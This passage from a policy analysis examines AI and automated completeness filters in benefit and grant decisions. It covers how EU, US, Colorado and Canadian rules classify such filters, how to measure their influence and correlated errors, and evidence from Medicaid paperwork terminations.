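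### The United States, Colorado and Canada

US federal agencies' use of AI is governed by M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding requests for important federal benefits.

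Like the test in *SCHUFA*, the "principal basis" test concerns how much the decision depends on the output. It is probably somewhat harder to meet, because an official can draw strongly on a score and still base the decision mainly on something else. This difference doesn't matter for a filter that rejects cases, because its finding is the only basis for the rejection. The bigger limitation is that the memorandum covers only federal agencies' own use of AI, so it wouldn't directly cover the tools that Missouri and Michigan use, even though those states' caseworkers administer federal food assistance.

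Colorado borrowed the European wording. Its 2024 AI law regulated systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and essential government services. It excluded any system intended to perform a "narrow procedural task", a term it didn't define. It also excluded everyday technologies such as calculators and spreadsheets, but only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, a condition it didn't attach to narrow procedural tasks. Read literally, the exclusion for those tasks therefore covered even a procedural tool that determined the result. It had no exception for profiling, and the law contained no instruction to read it narrowly.

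This exclusion seems never to have applied to anyone. Colorado's legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 after objections from industry, and by the spring of 2026 they were working on a replacement. The law is therefore more useful as an example of a badly drafted exclusion than as a guide to what companies must do.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has no comparable exclusion. It binds most federal departments and covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients or related assessments, even if they only assist the official who decides. Departments fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns each system to one of four levels based on its likely effects. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The department's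 other duties, such as explaining decisions and having experts review the system, also become stricter at higher levels.

IRCC, Canada's immigration department, classes triage as administrative in its strategy, which is hard to reconcile with the directive. Under government guidance on the directive, sorting cases by risk or priority is one way a system can contribute to an administrative decision. IRCC has also published impact assessments for its own visa triage tools, so in practice it accepts that they need the safeguards for automated decisions.

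### One checker under each set of rules

Suppose a claimant applies for housing benefit online and uploads her tenancy agreement and payslips. A language model checks whether every required document is there. If it can't find one, it rejects the claim and tells her to apply again. Caseworkers decide all other claims. Another version of the checker returns the incomplete claim, keeps the original application date and gives her a month to supply the document. The classifications below are estimates, since no court or regulator has ruled on such a system.

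| Rules | Rejects incomplete claims | Returns them for repair |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably high-risk | Probably exempt, if the check is purely technical |
| GDPR after *SCHUFA* | Probably an automated decision | Probably not, unless the delay does serious harm |
| US federal memorandum | High-impact | Arguably not high-impact |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| Canada's directive | Covered | Probably covered, at a low level |

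The first entry is the least certain, but a checker that rejects claims by itself would probably not be exempt. The Commission places systems intended to deny benefits on the high-risk list, classes even a flag as high-risk if it can lead to refusal, and says to read the exceptions narrowly. A provider could argue that looking for a payslip is as narrow and procedural as a task can be, and that the Commission exempts a completeness check for visas. But the visa example doesn't mention rejecting anyone, and in the Commission's general example the completeness check only sends forms back.

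Under the GDPR, the rejection is a solely automated decision even without *SCHUFA*, because software alone makes it. The office would have to show that a law authorises such rejections and provides suitable safeguards, or that losing the original application date doesn't affect the claimant significantly. The lack of a significant effect would be difficult to show if she also loses a month's rent. *SCHUFA* becomes relevant if the office responds by having a clerk approve each rejection. If the clerk approves nearly all of them without opening the files, the model is probably still making the decisions.

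The US and Canadian classifications apply only if a federal agency runs the checker. Colorado's depends on whether the law would have covered the benefits office, which is doubtful because it regulated those doing business in the state. Canada's rules might allow the model to keep rejecting claims without a caseworker if the impact assessment put it at one of the two lower levels, but the department would have to tell the claimant how to challenge the result.

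A law based only on the task would have to treat both versions alike, and Colorado's came closest to that. The other laws mostly distinguish between the versions by what the claimant loses after a failed check.

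## How much influence a filter has, and how to measure it

A filter's influence is the difference between the outcomes people get and the ones they would have got under some other arrangement. If a caseworker would have turned a claimant down anyway, she loses nothing but time when the filter rejects her. The number of rejections doesn't measure influence, because a program can stop 1,000 hopeless claims without changing any final outcome, while stopping ten claims changes at least one outcome if any of the ten would have succeeded.

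*Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), by the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, gives an example with the same structure. An armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt or be shot, and the man halts. If the man is a trained soldier who would have obeyed an unarmed sentry too, the threat made no difference, even though the sentry seems to have exercised power.

For a filter, let Y be 1 for an applicant who succeeds with the filter in place and 0 for one who doesn't, and let B be the same applicant's result under the alternative. Two totals are useful:

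- Gross influence = Σ |Y − B|, the number of applicants whose result changes.
- Net influence = Σ (Y − B), the change in the number of successes.

A filter's net influence on the number of grants can differ a lot from its influence on who gets them. A funder with money for 100 grants will probably award 100 whatever filter it uses, so the net influence is zero even if the filter changes the recipients.

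### Three comparisons

The result also depends on what the filter is compared with. The earlier hypothetical filter wrongly stopped 45 qualified applicants, about nine of whom were good enough to win.

With no filter, the reviewers would have seen all 45. (They would also have had 90 unqualified applications to read, and might have read everything less carefully.)

When the AI is compared with a human clerk, the result depends on which applicants the clerk would have stopped. Suppose the clerk would have wrongly stopped 40 qualified applicants, including 25 of the 45 the AI wrongly stops. The AI then stops 20 qualified applicants whom the clerk would have passed, and passes 15 whom the clerk would have stopped. Switching to the AI therefore changes the result of the check for 35 qualified applicants, about seven of them good enough to win. An official could still truthfully report that the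 AI is about as accurate as staff, because two checkers can have similar error rates while making different errors.

Comparing two thresholds for the same AI measures the influence of whoever chose the setting, who may be a manager or a vendor's engineer with no formal role in any decision. In the earlier example, the stricter setting doubled false rejections to 90, which excluded about nine more potential winners.

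Officials who defend AI filters usually compare them with a clerk doing the same check. That comparison is fair if clerks used to do the check and would do it again without the AI. But software can make it easy to enforce a rule that staff had ignored for years, such as a minimum font size. The right comparison is then with no filter at all, and every false rejection counts as the AI's influence.

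Comparing thresholds is easiest because an office can rerun the software on old files. Comparing the AI with a clerk requires a clerk to check the same files without seeing the AI's results. Comparing the filter with no filter is hardest because someone has to judge the merits of the stopped cases. The filter was supposed to save that work, so an office would normally do it only for a sample in an audit.

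### Blocking without choosing

Political scientists have had a similar argument about power. In the 1950s and early 1960s, some of them studied who ran American towns by looking at who got their way in actual decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also exercise power by sustaining "values and rules of procedure" that keep some issues from ever coming up. They later called this "nondecision-making". Premise 4 of the defence, that a person decides the merits, has the same weakness as those studies, because it considers only the cases that come up for decision.

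One of their examples comes from Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, where Dahl thought a citizens' commission had almost no power because it never initiated or vetoed the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might be so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. A filter can have this effect too. A claimant who knows she can't produce a payslip may never apply, and then a count of rejections won't include her. The formulas above include her only if the total covers people who would have applied under the alternative.

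Bachrach and Baratz's theory of nondecision-making doesn't fit AI filters perfectly. They defined power as getting someone to comply by threatening them, but a filter can close a file without anyone complying. This is closer to what they called force, which leaves the other person no choice. Nondecision-making also suggests that someone is protecting an interest, whereas a manager who installs a completeness checker may only want a shorter queue. Bachrach and Baratz did allow, though, that people can dominate others without being conscious of it.

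*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argued that the concept of nondecisions confused covert control with more general bias and didn't help empirical research. Filters are easier to study because software can record the files it stops, whereas nobody keeps a list of the issues a town never discussed. The exception is people who never applied, who are as hard to count as the issues missing in New Haven.

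Researchers who study the US Congress have a more exact theory of gatekeeping. Suppose a programme costs $50 million a year. The committee in charge wants to spend $60 million, but the median member of the chamber wants $30 million. If the committee sends the chamber a bill for $60 million, a majority can amend it to $30 million and pass it. The committee does better by sending nothing, which keeps spending at $50 million but can't raise it to $60 million.

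Denzau and Mackay published this kind of result in 1983. Shepsle and Weingast (1987) explain in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that a committee that lets a bill through may end up worse off than if it had blocked it. A committee that can only move first has "only blocking power" and little control over what happens to a bill it lets through.

A pure filter can guarantee that a proposal loses, but not that it wins. Someone using a completeness checker to get a particular chemist funded would have to block most of her stronger rivals, and the reviewers could still turn her down. This is the strongest argument for restricting AI to filters. An AI that ranks proposals or recommends winners can help a proposal as well as hurt it, without rejecting any.

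A filter is pure only if the reviewer at the next stage sees nothing from it except that a proposal passed. A reviewer who can see that the proposal barely passed is also getting an evaluation of it.

A filter also gains influence if it can act again later in the process. Shepsle and Weingast argued that congressional committees were so powerful, despite the weakness of gatekeeping alone, because their members also dominated the conferences that reconciled the House and Senate versions of a bill. There they could kill a version they disliked, and other members knew this and voted accordingly. A benefits office could create a similar effect by using one AI to check claims at intake and again before payment. A caseworker who expects the software to block payment without a payslip has little reason to accept a bank statement instead, even if the rules let her.

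The House can also force a bill out of a committee if 218 members sign a petition, though it rarely does. Grant reviewers usually can't retrieve proposals in a similar way, because they don't know which ones the filter stopped. *Gatekeeping*, by Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, uses "gatekeeping" to mean a first mover's unilateral right to enforce the status quo. An AI has that right in practice if nobody can reopen its rejections, but not if it only flags files for a clerk.

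### Fixed budgets and entitlements

The harm from a false rejection depends on whether someone else gets what the applicant would have received. Suppose a funder has 100 awards, and its filter wrongly rejects five of the 100 applicants who would have won. The reviewers give those five awards to the next five applicants on their list. The filter's gross influence is ten changed outcomes, five losses and five gains, while its net influence on the number of awards is zero. The funder loses only the difference in quality between the two groups of five, which may be too small to notice.

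Suppose that 800 people are eligible for a benefit that the law grants to everyone who qualifies. If the filter wrongly stops 5% of them and they can't repair the problem, 40 people get nothing. Nobody moves up to take their place, although the government spends less. Gross influence is 40 and net influence is −40. Under an entitlement like this one, the errors reduce the number of people who receive the benefit, whereas the same error rate in a competition would redistribute the awards. A cure period could reduce the 40 considerably, but those who recover their benefits may still suffer from the delay.

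Errors can also fall mostly on one group without changing the overall results much. If two equally deserving groups of 500 applicants have false rejection rates of 2% and 10%, the filter wrongly rejects 10 people from the first group and 50 from the second. That leaves 490 and 450, so the second group's share falls from 50% to 47.9%. If reviewers then choose 100 winners without bias, the filter has moved about two awards from the second group to the first. Someone who looked only at the list of winners would probably see nothing wrong, even though the filter wrongly rejected five times as many people from the second group.

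The effect grows if applicants face several filters. After five independent filters with these error rates, the second group would make up only 39.5% of the remaining applicants.

The four-fifths rule, a common American test for employment discrimination, would not detect the difference in this example. It flags any group whose pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, and here the rates are 90% and 98%, a ratio of 92%. When a filter passes nearly everyone, the ratio of false rejection rates (five to one here) is much more informative.

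Averages across many filters can hide even more. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, which screens job applicants for employers using online games. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 90%. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% failed the four-fifths test for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

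### Lenient filters and severe final stages

The number of winners a filter removes depends on the stage that follows it. The expected number is N × f × m, where N is the number of qualified applicants, f is the share the filter wrongly stops, and m is the chance that a stopped applicant would have won on the merits.

With 1,000 qualified applicants and a false rejection rate of 2%, the filter wrongly stops 20. One of those 20 would have succeeded if the final stage accepts 5% of applicants, and 18 would have if it accepts 90%. The defence is more persuasive in the first case, where the reviewers turn down 931 of the 980 applicants who pass the filter.

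The filter removes the same share of winners in both cases, though. It loses one of 50 in the first and 18 of 900 in the second, or 2% each time. Having severe reviewers is therefore little reassurance to a funder that mainly worries about missing its best projects.

The calculation also assumes that stopped applicants are about as strong as the others, but they may be weaker or stronger. If the filter mostly misreads careless applications, many of the people it stops would have failed anyway, so m is lower than average. If a scope check tends to reject unconventional research, m could be higher than average for a funder looking for original ideas.

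The defence is much weaker when the filter makes most of the rejections. Suppose the filter stops 850 of 1,000 applicants and a person then picks 100 of the remaining 150. A person decides the merits in every surviving case, but the filter has made 850 of the 900 rejections. The European Court of Human Rights also makes most of its rejections at the admissibility stage. Judges make those decisions, but if an AI made them, the court could hardly say that the AI played a minor part.

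### Many clerks or one shared model

So far the filter has belonged to one institution, but people often apply to several, and then it matters whether the institutions make the same mistakes. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same five institutions, and each institution wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
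| People never wrongly rejected | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| People wrongly rejected by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

Consider an example in which 100,000 eligible people each apply to five institutions, and each institution wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model on the same file in the same way, the chance is one in ten, because anyone rejected once is rejected every time. No institution would notice the difference in its own statistics, because each wrongly rejects 10,000 people either way. The shared model is better for most people, because 90% are never wrongly rejected, compared with about 59% when errors are independent. But an applicant it wrongly rejects can't get a different result by applying elsewhere.

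Both columns show extreme cases. Clerks aren't fully independent, since a faint scan is hard to read in every office and clerks often learn the same habits. Institutions that buy the same model may give it different instructions or thresholds.

Researchers call the sharing of one algorithm by many firms algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop and can lose it to a single disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan's influential paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) mentions the common worry that applicants might be locked out of a whole market, but its main concern is that firms could collectively make worse choices by sharing an algorithm, even if no sudden shock makes it fail.

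Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may share training data or an underlying model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that training systems on the same data reliably increased the number of people who got the same result from every system. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

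### What happens in job screening

The best evidence on correlated rejections comes from hiring, where people apply to many employers and a few vendors screen applicants for many of them. Most of these tools judge whether an applicant suits a job, which is much closer to judging the merits than checking for a signature is. But they are still filters, and the chance of repeated rejection is calculated the same way.

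The pymetrics data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Each model scored an applicant's gameplay from 0 to 1 and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers typically rejected those without further consideration.

Bommasani and colleagues compared how often applicants were rejected by every position they applied to with how often this would happen if the decisions were independent. The independent rate is the product of (1 − s) over those positions, where s is the share of its applicants that each position recommends. The observed rate was higher at every number of applications. It was 10% among people who applied to four positions and 4% among those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the rates would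 be about 3% and 0.02%.

Reused game results are a likelier cause of the correlation than shared models. The vendor, pymetrics, kept each person's results for 330 days and reused them, so different models scored the same performance. Employers mostly used different models, and very few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers. Institutions that share an upload portal could create the same kind of correlation, even if each runs its own checker.

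The researchers also had pymetrics rerun 495 models on 939 applicants, as if each person had applied for every job. Each applicant got at least 52 recommendations. When the researchers simulated a narrower, more realistic range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of total rejection there was close to what would be expected if employers decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive of centralised screening. This is plausible, but the comparison supports it less than it seems to, because Kline and colleagues designed the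 fictional applicants to be about equally appealing. Even employers with identical standards would have had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ a lot, and some of those who failed everywhere may have been unsuitable for the jobs. The pymetrics study didn't test whether the games predict performance at work, so its 4% rate of total rejection can't be treated as a rate of wrongful rejection.

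*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures shared mistakes more directly, by counting how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had chosen wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

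As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may increasingly affect the same people. Choosing a different vendor may therefore reduce shared errors less than an institution hopes.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have got none, since the firms would all have interviewed the same quarter. The firms were all filling the same job and some résumés were presumably a poor fit, so the 20% isn't an error rate. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable.

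A more recent experiment suggests that part of the correlation comes from post-training, the stage in which companies turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose, before and after post-training, which of two applicants to call for an interview. They varied the applicants' names and graduation dates to signal race, gender and age. All ten models rejected the same applicant in 5.6% of cases before post-training and in 17.3% afterwards.

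Much of this increase may be an improvement. The post-trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications, and good judges of applicants should agree more often than bad ones. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten. The rate of total rejection after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Employers who bought different models could therefore end up with much the same bias against older people. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the figures may not hold for the largest models.

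None of these experiments tested completeness checks. Good models will presumably agree on nearly all ordinary files, because a question such as whether a payslip is attached usually has a right answer. Their shared mistakes would mostly involve unusual documents, such as a handwritten payslip, and would repeatedly affect the people who have them.

### Whether shared errors leave more people out

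Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is overstated. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing an algorithm changes who those ten are. A firm whose favourite candidate has gone elsewhere will hire the next one down, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all. They also argue that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, since there is only one ranking to examine.

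Simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this. When each firm could hire only one person and each person could take only one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, if all the firms used the same model. The most attractive applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on both Bommasani papers, objects to monoculture partly because people whom an algorithm screens out never get human consideration. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. This seems right about applicants who would have been rejected anyway, but a filter with false rejections also stops some people who would have got the job if they had been considered.

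The argument from a fixed number of jobs works fairly well for grants. If several funders share a faulty filter, they still spend their budgets, and the harm is that the same scientists keep losing to slightly weaker competitors. The argument doesn't work for entitlements. Hedden and Raghavan concede that a shared algorithm excludes more people if everyone above a fixed score succeeds, but they consider this unrealistic for hiring because it assumes that using different algorithms would create more jobs. Benefits do work roughly this way, since everyone who meets the conditions is supposed to be paid. If the offices that handle housing, childcare and disability payments all use a checker that can't read a handwritten payslip, a claimant with no other evidence may lose all three payments, and no other claimant receives the money.

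## Completeness and eligibility checks in public benefits

Premise 3 of the defence, that errors are few, evenly spread and correctable, should be most plausible in benefits offices, where many checks only establish whether a claimant returned a form or attached a payslip. US states have run such checks on tens of millions of people, and economists have studied who fails them. Almost all of this evidence concerns paperwork rules and conventional software, so it can't show how often an AI would misread a payslip. But it shows what happens after an office asks people for one, and this applies to AI checks too, because a claimant who never receives the office's letter loses her benefit whether a person or a machine would have checked her reply.

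### Medicaid terminations for missing paperwork

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. States suspended most removals during the pandemic and then, mainly in 2023 and 2024, reviewed everyone's eligibility. According to *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, by the health policy research group KFF, states renewed coverage for over 56 million people and removed over 25 million. Of those removed, 69%, or roughly 17 million, lost coverage for procedural reasons.

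KFF calls a termination procedural when a state couldn't verify whether someone was eligible, typically because the person didn't complete the renewal. Such a termination isn't necessarily a mistake. A woman who had found a job with health insurance might ignore the renewal letter, and the state would count her the same way as a woman whose letter went to an old address. The 17 million is therefore an upper limit on the number of eligible people who lost coverage this way, and the true number could be much lower.

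The number of eligible people who lost Medicaid for procedural reasons probably wasn't small. Fortune (2024) reported that even before the pandemic, 1 million to 1.5 million people dropped off Medicaid each month, many of whom still qualified. Five states removed more than half of the people they reviewed and five removed fewer than a fifth, according to KFF's *Despite increases in Medicaid/CHIP enrollment overall in most states*. Differences in income between states might explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it. States tried to reduce procedural terminations by contacting more people, yet the share of terminations that were procedural fell only from 74% in the first month to 66% in the twelfth.

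Data from Arkansas give a better estimate of wrongful removals because researchers asked people there whether they met the conditions. In 2018 the state began requiring some Medicaid members, at first those aged 30 to 49, to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. They had to report their hours on a website that closed at 9 p.m., and anyone who failed to report for three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the scheme in 2019.

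In *Medicaid Work Requirements*, Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states before and after Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement took effect. The share of low-income Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, and employment didn't change significantly. More than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. A third hadn't heard of the requirement, and 44% weren't sure whether it applied to them.

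The 95% describes everyone the policy targeted, not just the people who lost coverage, but it allows a rough estimate of how many removals were wrong. Out of every 100 people subject to the rule, the state removed about 25 from coverage, although at most five of the 100 failed to qualify. Even if all five were among those removed, at least 20 of the 25 removals (80%) were false rejections. The survey answers may be somewhat wrong, and the survey may not have covered exactly the same people as the rule. But the share who didn't qualify would have to be more than twice as large for most of the removals to have been correct.

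Federal and state officials disagreed with this reading. Alex Azar, then the US health secretary, noted that only 1,452 of the 18,000 had reapplied, and took this as "a fairly strong indication" that the others had found jobs and insurance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arkansas’ Medicaid work requirement left people uninsured without boosting employment* (2019). His inference is weak, because someone who has never heard of the rule may not find out that she has lost coverage until she needs a doctor, and because the survey found more uninsured people. A spokeswoman for Arkansas Medicaid made the better objection that a proper evaluation would follow the same people over time.

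### Whether paperwork screens out those who need help least

Some economists hold that losing applicants to paperwork can be useful, because those who give up tend to need help least. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser explained the mechanism in *Targeting Transfers Through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). Suppose claiming a $60 benefit means waiting in line for two hours. Someone who could earn $40 an hour loses $80 by waiting, so she stays away, while someone without work loses very little and joins the line. The wait screens out better-off people without anyone examining their finances.

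In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) studied enrolment in a cash transfer programme across 400 Indonesian villages. In randomly chosen villages, officials identified likely households and automatically gave them an asset test. In the rest, people had to travel to a registration site and wait to take the same test. Recipients in the villages where people had to apply were poorer, with consumption about a fifth lower, mostly because better-off households didn't apply. But making the application harder still, for example by moving the site farther away, didn't improve the selection further.

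In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) ran an experiment with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food benefits but didn't receive them. Over nine months, 6% of those who were sent nothing enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter about their likely eligibility and 18% of those who also got an offer of help with the application. The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled without either, so the obstacles had been keeping out people who were, on average, less needy.

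The extra people who enrolled in Pennsylvania were less needy but still eligible, so a filter that stopped them would still be rejecting people wrongly, though with less harm. The economists' argument is strongest when the money saved goes to somebody poorer, but under an entitlement it usually goes back to the government.

The theory also assumes that the obstacle burdens better-off people more. This is plausible for a wait, since their time is worth more, but much less so for a document request. Finding an old payslip or understanding an official letter is often harder for people who are ill, move frequently or read poorly, many of whom the programme exists to help.

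In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found this pattern in US disability benefits after the closure of Social Security offices, where staff help people apply. They compared areas that had lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs later. Applications fell by 10% after a closure, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. For example, if 50 of 100 applicants succeeded before a closure, 42 of 90 would succeed after it, which is eight fewer awards from ten fewer applications. Either the people who gave up were unusually likely to qualify, or some who still applied failed because nobody had helped them with the file. The losses were largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

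Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey. This is a point in favour of AI filters, since clearing routine files quickly could give staff more time to help everyone else.

Tatiana Homonoff and Jason Somerville isolated the effect of a deadline in *Program Recertification Costs* (2021). Households in San Francisco that receive food benefits must periodically prove that they still qualify, which involves an interview. The office assigned interview dates effectively at random, but every household had to finish the process by the end of the month. A household assigned the 3rd therefore had weeks to reschedule or find a missing document, while one assigned the 28th had only days. Households with the latest dates were about a fifth less likely to keep their benefits than those with the earliest.

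Because the dates were effectively random, households with late dates were no less likely to be eligible than those with early dates. The additional households that failed would have passed with an earlier date, so nearly all of them were false rejections. Homonoff and Somerville also found little sign that these households were less needy. An AI that checks documents perfectly could cause the same losses if it reports a missing page two days before the deadline. In that case, giving households extra time to correct their applications would help more than making the AI more accurate.

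### Indiana's automated system

In 2006 Indiana hired IBM to modernise applications for Medicaid, food benefits and cash assistance, under a ten-year contract worth more than $1 billion. Until then, each caseworker had looked after particular families. The new system used online forms, call centres and a central site for scanning documents, and any available worker could pick up the next task on a case. None of this was AI, and people made many of the mistakes. But contractors collected and checked the documents while state employees kept the final decision, which is much like the division of labour that officials now defend.

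Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that Indiana denied more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in an earlier three-year period. A recession began during those years, so part of the increase may reflect more people applying. But an unsigned page or a missed phone call could also lead to a denial notice for failure to cooperate, often without any mention of what was missing. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), decided after the governor had cancelled the contract, Indiana's Supreme Court held that such notices explained too little to satisfy due process.

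Some errors were corrected too late to help the person affected. Eubanks describes Omega Young, who missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital with ovarian cancer. The state ended her coverage, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, measured the effect of IBM's system by comparing the Indiana counties that used it, about two-thirds of the total, with those that did not. This comparison is more reliable than a count of denials. A year after a county switched, enrolment had fallen by 15% for food benefits, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid. The Medicaid decline largely persisted after Indiana abandoned the system.

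Wu and Meyer found that the system mainly screened out less needy people among new applicants, as Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory predicts, but more needy people among existing recipients. This may be because new applicants can decide whether the benefit is worth the trouble, whereas existing recipients often lose it unintentionally by missing a letter. That would fit the results from Pennsylvania and San Francisco. It doesn't fit the results from the disability offices, where obstacles at the application stage kept out people who qualified, so the stage can't fully explain who gets screened out.

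### Automated checks for the new work requirements

A federal law passed in 2025 will apply a rule like Arkansas's to much of the country. The roughly 20 million adults who have Medicaid through its expansion to more low-income people will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, or qualify for an exemption. States must check this when people apply and at least every six months afterwards, starting in January 2027. On 13 November 2026 the Trump administration let states wait until July 2027 before removing anyone (Galewitz, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, 2026). States that wait must still run the checks (ABC News, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, 2026), so they could find out, before anyone loses coverage, how many people the checks would wrongly exclude.

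Few states had firm plans to use AI for this as of early 2026. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 43 jurisdictions that must apply the rule. Six (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma) planned to use AI, and 21 were undecided. Five of the six wanted it to process documents and better match people to official records. Four wanted it to support eligibility staff, and two wanted it to search medical claims for signs that someone is too ill to work. The uses in the survey did not include refusing coverage, although three states also listed "back-end automation", a term too vague to rule that out.

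None of the six seems to have published error rates for these tools. The early results come from Nebraska, which began applying the rule in May 2026 and mostly relies on ordinary record matching. Its software first searches the state's own data. People pass automatically if they earned at least $580 in a month, the federal minimum wage for 80 hours, or if their medical records show a serious condition and evidence of its severity, such as a hospital stay. Drew Gonshorowski, the state's Medicaid director, told Tradeoffs (2026), a health policy podcast, that this settles about 74% of cases. The state asks everyone else for evidence. They have 30 days to reply or they may lose coverage, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services (2026), and Gonshorowski said staff review each denial several times.

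Nebraska's software can therefore pass people by itself but can't reject them. This surely prevents many wrongful removals, because people who pass automatically don't have a letter to answer. But those who don't pass face the same paperwork people have always faced, and are still rejected if they don't respond.

The state considers the results a success. A spokesperson said that 93% of existing members had kept their coverage and that 86% of affected applicants had met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion, as reported by Pradhan (2026), in *Nebraska Rushed Medicaid Work Rules*. The 93% looks less impressive next to Gonshorowski's figure. If the software settled 74% of cases, only 26% of members had to supply anything, and the 7% who lost coverage amount to about a quarter of that group. (The two figures cover different months, so this is only approximate.)

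Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that 92% of members who lost coverage at renewal had failed to provide information the state requested; the state had not found them ineligible. At least 1,090 people lost coverage or failed to get it because of the work reporting requirement. The state put another 4,434 applicants in a category called "any other reason". If even a quarter of them also failed to get coverage because of paperwork, the total would double.

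Errors are also unlikely to be evenly spread, because the software can pass only people whom official records describe well. In focus groups that Tolbert and colleagues ran, state officials expected matching to settle the cases of 60% to 80% of current members. New applicants have no Medicaid claims that could prove an illness. One state's officials expected to have the most trouble with gig workers, homeless people and those too ill to work, and doubted that vendors' new products would supply data on them. A better language model wouldn't solve this by itself, because the records it would need don't exist.

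Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha, may be one of the people whose exemptions didn't show up in the records. He told Pradhan that soon after his kidney cancer diagnosis, a hospital called to say he was no longer insured, and that a call centre later said he hadn't met the work requirement. He also has diabetes, lung disease and a long history of drug addiction. The law exempts people with serious medical conditions or substance use disorders, so he probably should have kept his coverage. He cancelled a scan and lost a month waiting to see a specialist, a delay that reinstating him can't undo.

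Gonshorowski regards the number of appeals as the "ultimate bellwether" of whether Nebraska is getting its decisions right, but appeals reveal only some errors because people who give up are not counted. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) report in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* that conventional eligibility software in Michigan wrongly denied Medicaid to Marie Noon, a disabled former bank manager, in 2025. It took her months to get the decision reversed, and she wanted to give up several times. Someone less used to dealing with institutions would quite likely have done so, and the state would have counted one fewer appeal.

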